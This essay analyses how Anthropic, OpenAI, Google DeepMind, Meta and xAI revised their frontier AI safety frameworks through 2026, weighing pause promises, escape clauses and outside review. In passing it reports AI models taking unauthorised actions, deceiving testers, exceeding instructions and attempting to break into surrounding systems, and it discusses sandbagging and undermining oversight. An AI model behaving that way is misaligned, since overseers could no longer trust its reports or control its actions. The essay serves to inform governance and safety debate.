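The theory of time inconsistency began with a policymaker who shared the public's goals. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, observes that people naturally complain about a greedy government or a society with conflicting goals. Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because it required neither, and their government would still gain from being unable to break its promise. AI companies do have goals that conflict with the public's. Many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and a company that invests heavily in reducing them may lose ground to its rivals. An AI company therefore might not gain from being unable to break its promise, so we can't assume that it will look for ways to bind itself.

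Amador and colleagues also discuss a case that fits AI companies better, in which people spend too little on something that benefits their neighbours. A minimum can help there too, but Amador and colleagues add that ruling out payments is less natural here, because governments can tax harmful behaviour directly. If a regulator could measure how far a safeguard fell short, a fine might work better than a minimum. The case for a minimum is therefore strongest where nobody can measure the shortfall well enough to set a fine.

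It is less clear that need has an upper limit in AI than in saving. A company might argue that a reckless rival is about to build something far more dangerous, and that almost any shortcut would be justified if it let the company get there first. Amador and colleagues show that if extreme needs have no limit and are common enough, complete flexibility can be the best policy. Anyone who defends a minimum safety standard therefore has to argue, against companies that want an escape clause for competition, that some shortcuts are never worth taking, whatever a rival does.

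Outsiders can also see much less at an AI company than they could at the Bundesbank. The bank's critics knew when it had missed its target and could follow the economic events that might excuse the miss. A missing AI safeguard may cause no visible harm for years, then cause a great deal. In the meantime, experts who want to know whether a revision was justified depend largely on the company's own tests.

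Finally, unlike a central bank, an AI firm has to compete with rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking AI firms that continuously choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to a race at full speed. Each firm may hold back because it expects that speeding up would provoke the other to race. This gives both firms a reason to keep a promise without a regulator, provided each can see what the other is doing. But the punishment for breaking the promise is a race, which endangers the public as well as the firm that broke it. The threat does the public little harm while it works, but could do great harm if one firm mistook a rival's harmless revision for the start of a race.

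## What has Anthropic changed in its policy since 2023?

Five of the nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy date from 2026. The table sorts the main changes by their effect on the company's duties.

| Version | Took effect | Duties added or raised | Duties dropped, lowered or recast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First thresholds, safeguards and promise to pause | None (first version) |
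| 2.0 | October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tests every six months instead of three; general standards in place of fixed tests and lists of controls |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes | End of the duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | None | Exclusion of insiders from a security standard |
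| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk Reports, a public Roadmap, some external review | Narrower duties to delay, dependent on rivals, in place of the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | None | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | New powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold extended to less destructive weapons | The same threshold now requires expert-level ability |
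| 3.4 | July 2026 | Public notice of every redaction | Fewer staff with access to unredacted Risk Reports |

### Four lapses and a longer interval

The first version was precise enough for Anthropic to break it. The company had to test its models every three months, using tests that would give warning well before a model became dangerous. The safety margin was sixfold, measured in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with improvements in training methods. When Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, it disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short:

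- it finished its latest round of tests three days late;
- it replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although on one reading the text required an update;
- some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step;
- the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps systematically. In the other three cases, it changed the rule. It doubled the interval to six months, settled the ambiguity about replacing tests, and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet predict one with confidence.

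A good argument for the longer interval is that Anthropic had found quarterly deadlines pushed its teams to test often instead of improving the tests, and poor tests are of little use even when they are on time. But a three-day delay did not call for three more months. Anthropic could have kept the deadline and explained the delay. It concluded from its first year that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track compliance better. Those aims can conflict, because a company can report a three-day delay only if it has set an exact date.

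In Version 2.0, Anthropic also loosened some duties and described the changes as clarifications. It removed a commitment to protect models at the lower level, ASL-2, against "scaled attacks" and distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The change log reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists this removal in an entry that begins "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models". Anthropic's reason was that ASL-2 models could not yet do serious harm. That reason may justify the change, but the change still reduced the company's obligations.

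Anthropic also turned one threshold into a "checkpoint". The first policy automatically required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, while version 2.0 required only further tests and faster preparation. In return, the company took on new duties to write up its evidence, seek internal criticism and consult outside experts.

### Two small edits in 2025

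Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On its web page of policy updates, Anthropic called the changes minor. It listed the new threshold and a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It did not mention there that it had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Anthropic disclosed that in the policy's own change log instead.

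Anthropic dropped its promise to explain how it would recognise the next level of danger before coming close to it. The company considered this needlessly complex because dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels.

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed a single footnote. The ASL-3 security standard specifies which kinds of thieves Anthropic must protect its model weights from. It already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a capable foreign intelligence service. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic activated the standard for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4.

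Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the biological threat at this level involves large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and they are more likely to bypass the safeguards with a jailbreak than to steal the model. Second, few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who leaked the weights online could give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic may still be right that such a leak is unlikely.

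The timing has two possible explanations. Staff preparing to meet the standard may have looked at it closely for the first time and found a requirement that did little good, or they may have found one that they could not meet in time. Either would have led to the same edit in the same week. An outside audit of the company's security on 13 May, against the old wording, could have shown which explanation was correct.

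### The promise to pause and its escape clause

Every version up to 2.2 contained a much larger promise, which Williams and Freund describe as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Each version also had an escape clause, which grew broader over time.

Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

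Version 2.0 dropped the requirement for an emergency of that kind. The clause now applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Anthropic would not have to consult a government before using the clause, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

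Version 3.0 no longer includes the earlier kind of promise to pause, so it has little need for an escape clause. Instead, an appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model based on what its rivals are doing. The table compares the old and new approaches to such a model when Anthropic cannot show that it has contained the risk.

| Position of rivals | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
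|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival is close | Pause | Delay for as long as Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all close rivals are safe | Pause | Delay until Anthropic is at least as safe as they are |
| A close rival is careless | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the escape clause | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell | Pause | No duty to delay |

The change in the last row may matter most. Uncertainty about rivals now removes the duty to pause, which it did not do under the old policy. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether a scenario applies. AI companies keep much of their safety work secret, so strong evidence about every close rival will be hard to get.

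These duties also apply only to models that can speed up AI research, because that is how Anthropic defines a highly capable model. A model that crossed only the threshold for novel biological weapons would not trigger a delay under the appendix.

### What version 3.0 put in its place

For each threshold, version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic promises to cover more uses of its models with protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 set. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the weights. That would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic promises to work towards this standard but does not commit to meeting it alone.

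Anthropic justified the split as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

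The argument is strongest if rivals would keep racing during a pause by a leading company, and weakest if the pause would help them justify slowing down too. Anthropic's history gives some support to the second possibility. In the same month, Anthropic credited its first policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, although a company gives up far less by adopting a framework than by pausing.

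Anthropic dropped the promise but must now give the public more information. In each Risk Report, it must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models add more. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it must also compare itself with competitors and report what it has done to encourage regulation. This keeps some of the conditions attached to the old escape clause.

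For many safeguards, however, Anthropic must now comply or explain. It will keep to the practices it describes in a Risk Report, or it will "track and report" noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. It says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not raise the risk significantly. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop a model if a safeguard was missing, but now it may instead report the missing safeguard months later.

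An external reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The reviewer gets an almost unredacted copy, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can trigger the review by deciding that the omissions are important.

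The rewritten policy keeps the ASL-3 protections against biological weapons, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the yearly outside check on procedure. It also keeps a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously and a ban on agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents.

### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic says the old policy worked best as a "forcing function". Because the company could not launch certain models without ASL-3 safeguards, staff built better classifiers than they might otherwise have. The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, is meant to keep that pressure on, but its goals are not "hard commitments", and missing one does not block a launch. The Roadmap should work as well as the old policy if the pressure came from publicity alone, but less well if it came from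 the threat of a blocked launch.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of the goals the company has finished or changed, so readers can check the early results.

| Goal | Original target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
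| Plan and cost a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, by Anthropic's account |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
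| Find jailbreaks better than bug-bounty participants do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal had the clearest test. Anthropic compared its automated system with the best human submissions on eight questions for each of three generations of classifier, a total of 24 comparisons. The system did better in 23 and tied in one. It took between 24 and 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had published the standard eight months earlier.

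The postponement is harder to assess. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it by four and a half months to free staff for more general security work. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it had done little on the physical security the goal also required. Keeping the May deadline might have produced a worse plan, or the same plan sooner.

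Anthropic's goal on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave, is a clearer example of a goal being narrowed. At first the goal was to update the public text within 90 days of a relevant internal update. In July the company "clarified" that the 90 days would run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. It could therefore use a revised constitution in training for months before the 90 days began.

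Anthropic (2026) retired the whole goal eighteen days after its target date and acknowledged that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely running a new check on its training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Finding nothing new is a sensible reason to drop a check that duplicates others, but a safeguard against rare events will usually find nothing even when it works.

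Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot meet it. In both cases, it gave other reasons for the change, such as better uses for its staff. Yet a company that is failing to meet a goal will often decide, quite possibly in good faith, that its staff could do something more useful.

The Roadmap is also out of date with the policy it belongs to. In October it still described the threshold for novel biological weapons in terms that Anthropic had replaced in May.

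### What the Trust can do

The amendments after February 2026 were smaller. In version 3.1 Anthropic reworded its AI-research threshold, which it changed again in July, and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. It called the changes "mostly clarificatory". One concerned internal feedback on Risk Reports, for which Anthropic had promised comments from "separate internal reviewers" in version 3.0. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) committed it only to soliciting comprehensive internal feedback, without requiring that the reviewers be separate.

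Version 3.2 was the one amendment that only added duties. Under it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review of all or part of any Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it about them. The Trust now also receives regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. Version 3.0 already required both the Trust and the board to approve any Risk Report that relied heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead.

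These powers mostly help the Trust get information. The policy gives it no general veto over releases, and the reviews it requests can be private, so the public may never learn the results. The board must consult the Trust on amendments but does not need its consent. The board could therefore remove the Trust's power to demand a review even if the Trust objected, though directors might hesitate to defy a body that has a say in their appointment.

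Outside review has begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers part of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review.

Version 3.4 narrowed another check, employees' access to unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised this access to all staff with regular clearance, and had pointed out that they could object if the public version hid too much. It now promises unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest. Anthropic can choose who those 200 are, although that is still many potential objectors, and a growing company has good reason to restrict its most sensitive information. The same amendment requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version, which it had already done voluntarily.

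### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, took significant responsibility for the change and said he had pushed for it for about a year. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people had easily come to believe Anthropic had committed to pause whatever others did, and he blamed the company for that. He also argued that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work, and he welcomed the Roadmap, the Risk Reports and the move towards external review.

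Critics object both to the loss of the old promise and to the weakness of the new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, even if it did everything the new text required. He pointed out that a company that promises to make a strong argument for safety also decides what counts as one. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, took a middle position and came to view the change more favourably after studying the new reports.

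Karnofsky is right about the warning, since anyone who read the whole policy could have found the escape clauses. But those clauses were exceptions, and the main promise did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models, and its only condition, "unless we have implemented safety and security measures", concerns Anthropic's own safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) opens the same way. Karnofsky says he was already pushing for a change at about the time the company published these versions.

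Anthropic's own account is the strongest evidence against the claim that its policy was always conditional. In version 3.0, it wrote that the previous policy had committed it to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It added that the situation it feared, in which one company paused while careless rivals continued, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore amended the promise in case it later needed a way out, rather than using the existing escape clause.

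Anthropic broke no rule by doing this, since its procedure allowed the board to approve any change, and it had not yet reached the point at which the old policy would have required a halt. But it did withdraw a promise that employees, legislators and rivals could reasonably have relied on. Nine months later, in November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

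The company's next actions complicate the critics' case. It had already paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026), and staff it moved to other work had to meet security criteria before returning to their old roles. At the end of November it also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The company therefore paused some of its work twice in three months, although it had no binding duty to do so.

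Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the first of these slowdowns a good start. But he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to accept part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but hopes to "formalize over time" the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken. Until it does, Anthropic can reverse those steps without amending its policy.

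## How have other developers changed their frameworks?

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its original Preparedness Framework of December 2023. Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases something dangerous, and it came ten months before Anthropic made its own duty to delay depend on its rivals. Google DeepMind has since gone further than OpenAI in some respects, because its framework allows it to consider rivals' conduct without the conditions that OpenAI attached.

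### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document". Under that framework, OpenAI rated each danger from a model as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards were in place. It could release the model only if the ratings with safeguards were medium or lower, and develop it further only if they were high or lower.

Version 2 kept only the top two levels, because the others had played no part in how OpenAI ran the framework. OpenAI also stopped re-rating models after adding safeguards, a practice it now called a "flawed approach". A model trained to refuse test questions will get a low rating even if a determined user can get round the refusals. OpenAI now measures what the model can do without safeguards and then assesses each safeguard separately. It may release a model at the High level once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize"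 the risk. The change probably gives OpenAI a better picture of its protections, but outsiders can no longer check a release against a simple rule about ratings.

The list of dangers changed too.

| Danger in the 2023 framework | Treatment in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with thresholds and required safeguards |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Moved to research |
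| Cyberattacks | Tracked |
| Model autonomy: improving AI itself | Tracked |
| Model autonomy: surviving and copying itself, or acting alone for long periods | Moved to research |
| Persuasion | Removed from the framework |

OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not meet the new criteria for a tracked danger. To qualify, a harm had to be severe, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also had to be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse.

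Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quoting the Critical threshold from 2023, which described content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests. A model that could do that might well cause severe harm. Under its criteria, OpenAI could better argue that nobody has a good test for mass persuasion, but that would have justified moving persuasion to the research list along with nuclear weapons.

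The research list also includes two abilities that would make other tests and protections unreliable. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The other is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that supervise the model. OpenAI promises to study the dangers on this list and develop better ways to measure them, but describes its further steps only as a "potential response".

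The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The old framework had one sentence on alignment. But the post found the proposed safeguards inadequate and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

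### When a rival has weaker safeguards

In the change log, OpenAI introduces the new permission with the words "Clarify our focus on marginal risk". The permission loosens the framework, because OpenAI may require less of itself when another developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical ability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. The clause is slightly wider than OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which mentions only a release.

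OpenAI must first be "able to rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of danger, but only if:

- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

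OpenAI decides whether these conditions hold. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, but nobody outside the company has to confirm anything.

The third condition is weak by itself, since almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The first is stronger because it concerns the overall risk, not just OpenAI's share of it. The second lets outsiders notice when OpenAI uses the clause.

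However, OpenAI may not need the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, the group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient without a formal adjustment or the public acknowledgement that goes with it.

Coggins and colleagues were more critical in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework Does Not Guarantee Any AI Risk Mitigation Practices* (2025). They studied version 2 using affordance analysis, which classifies actions by whether a document demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows them. They found that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of the risks in a general catalogue of AI risks, and that it allows the chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities. The first finding is a weak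 criticism, since OpenAI wrote the framework only for severe harms. The second is more serious, because under version 2 High models "must" have sufficient safeguards, but the chief executive can accept whatever risk remains.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It describes possible safeguards for High models in detail, but not for Critical ones. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

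On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for its model Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" its framework. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged the safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

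Whether OpenAI met its duty to halt is debatable. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. By the time OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical, it believed it had the necessary safeguards, so the declaration did not require it to stop anything, and a company that wanted to avoid a halt would have timed its declaration the same way.

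But OpenAI had published its doubts 25 days earlier, and it made real sacrifices while those doubts lasted. It estimated that its new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results, but they directly concern the danger that had caused the pause.

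OpenAI's promised revision took longer than the release. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify this. Its *Safety* news page lists no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI described its current practice, from research to release, in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

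OpenAI therefore tightened its practice well before revising the text of its framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had also published a separate document on its legal duties, describing the Preparedness Framework as that document's foundation. Tightening practice first is better than waiting for the text to change, but rules that exist only in practice are easier to relax because no change log records the change.

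### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this the same day, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

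OpenAI could have lowered its standard, but it gave up an improved product instead. This is good evidence that a standard the company can rewrite may still stop a release. OpenAI gave up less than it might have, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks and the company still had a leading model to sell.

Outsiders could verify that OpenAI had made a public statement and that it did not release the model in October. They could not check the test results or find out what the bar was, when OpenAI had set it, or how far the model had fallen short. "The bar" might have come from the Preparedness Framework, which treats deception as a sign that a model's safeguards may fail, or from a separate internal standard. A company can also cancel a product without having a framework.

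The framework did little to help outsiders find out about the cancelled model. Version 2 promises information about test results for major deployments, which excludes models that OpenAI never deploys. OpenAI confirmed its decision only after a newspaper had reported it, so there may be other cancelled models that nobody outside the company knows about. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how often OpenAI's standards stop a release, which they would need to know to judge how strict those standards are.

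### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, followed by version 2.0 in February 2025, version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. All four are based on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) addressed both misuse and deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The company widened the range of dangers again in version 3.0 by adding harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. The two companies disagreed about whether much the same danger belonged in a safety framework.

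Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is mostly stricter than the previous version. It added two lower thresholds, for harm that is "significant" but not yet "severe". One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers a model whose understanding of its own situation and ability to act stealthily might let it undermine human control. The company also now recommends stronger security for models that people could misuse, with added protections against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks and a round-the-clock incident response team.

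In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI judged the update a meaningful improvement but found much of it vague. Google DeepMind does not explain how a significant weapons risk differs from a severe one. In a new governance section, the company states that staff have responsibilities and can escalate problems, but does not name who can block a release. It may consult outsiders "as needed", but does not specify when that would be. Version 3.1 was the only version to appear without a press release.

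The framework also lets Google DeepMind avoid the stricter requirements. When a model crosses a misuse threshold, the company can either meet the recommended level of security or decide that its existing security is adequate. It can decide this on the grounds that its security matches the protection of other models with similar capabilities, or that the benefits of releasing the model's weights publicly outweigh the risks. The higher recommendation may therefore change nothing if rivals' security is poor.

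Google DeepMind also takes rivals into account when it assesses its safeguards against misuse. It reasons that its own model probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few protections. The table compares how the two companies do this.

| Decision | What counts about rivals | Standard that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI formally adjusts its safeguards | A rival's dangerous system lacks comparable safeguards | More protection than the rival has, and no meaningful rise in overall risk |
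| OpenAI carries out an ordinary safeguard review | Other dangerous models and their known safeguards | Risk "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind reviews safeguards against misuse | Public models with similar abilities and few safeguards | Remaining risk "acceptable" |
| Google DeepMind reviews the security of a model's weights | Security of models with similar abilities or risks | "Adequate" security, which may mean only matching other models |

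OpenAI's formal clause requires the company to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's and to admit that it is using the clause. Google DeepMind's tests for accepting a risk include neither condition. If several companies each assess their own model by how much risk it adds to that from the others, each could conclude that its safeguards are good enough while the combined risk grows.

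### Meta and xAI

Meta built a similar comparison into its thresholds. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once two companies have models that can do the same thing, either can argue that its own is not unique. OpenAI borrowed from Meta's framework when it wrote its criteria for tracked dangers, and it took the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards from Anthropic. Weak provisions could spread through this kind of borrowing, as good ones do.

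xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 and a full *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025. Unlike most developers, it committed to specific numbers. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about dangerous subjects, and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Anyone can see when xAI changes a number like that. But a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed, so a precise commitment can still be an undemanding one.

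### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, a French non-profit, compares frameworks with good risk management in other safety-critical industries. In July 2025 it scored Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. The versions then in force included Anthropic's 2.2, OpenAI's version 2, Google DeepMind's 2.0 and xAI's draft.

A fuller SaferAI study in December 2025 scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so developers could improve a good deal without inventing anything new. The study scored only the written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework requires. For example, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra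 would not have raised its score.

METR counted common elements in its comparison from the same month but did not grade them. It too covered Anthropic's version 2.2 and OpenAI's version 2. METR counted the frameworks with conditions for halting development before Anthropic decided to drop its promise to pause, so the number may since have fallen.

### After Anthropic's change

When Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, Williams and Freund feared that other developers would follow. Its two closest competitors did not obviously do so. The next version of Google DeepMind's framework, two months later, added thresholds and raised its security standard. OpenAI tightened its practice without changing its framework's text.

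The Future of Life Institute's panel judged both companies more harshly in July because of their weaker commitments to pause. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can add thresholds while promising less about what it will do when it reaches them. The panel's finding does not show that Anthropic started the trend. OpenAI wrote its clause about rivals in 2025, and Anthropic had its own version in 2024.

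## Can outsiders tell whether a revised threshold has been crossed?

When a developer says its models are below a threshold, outsiders usually have to take its word for it. The best-documented exception is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published three assessments of Anthropic's evidence in 2026, and METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks on the longest one.

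The danger is that AI could do so much of the work of building better AI that its abilities grow faster than anyone can test or guard against them. Anthropic has warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of its own development. This kind of threshold is harder to measure than one for biological weapons, because it concerns the speed of a whole company's research as well as what one model can do.

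### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

In March 2025, Anthropic split its original threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model with aims of its own and explained how the company had reduced them.

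By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to apply this test. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had partly addressed the problem when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, by promising a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks after publishing the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the test.

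| Version of the policy | What counts as crossing | Main duties on crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2, lower level | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research | Write an affirmative case |
| 2.1 and 2.2, upper level | A model can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute | Adopt stronger safeguards, or pause |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue Roadmap goals; delay in some cases, depending on rivals |
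| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but explicitly measured by what AI can do and not by researchers' productivity | The same |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubled pace due largely to AI | The same |

As Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research, it also reduced the duties attached to it. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 committed Anthropic, acting on its own, only to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. A separate threshold, for models that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, now requires Anthropic to describe a model's abilities and how it monitors the model.

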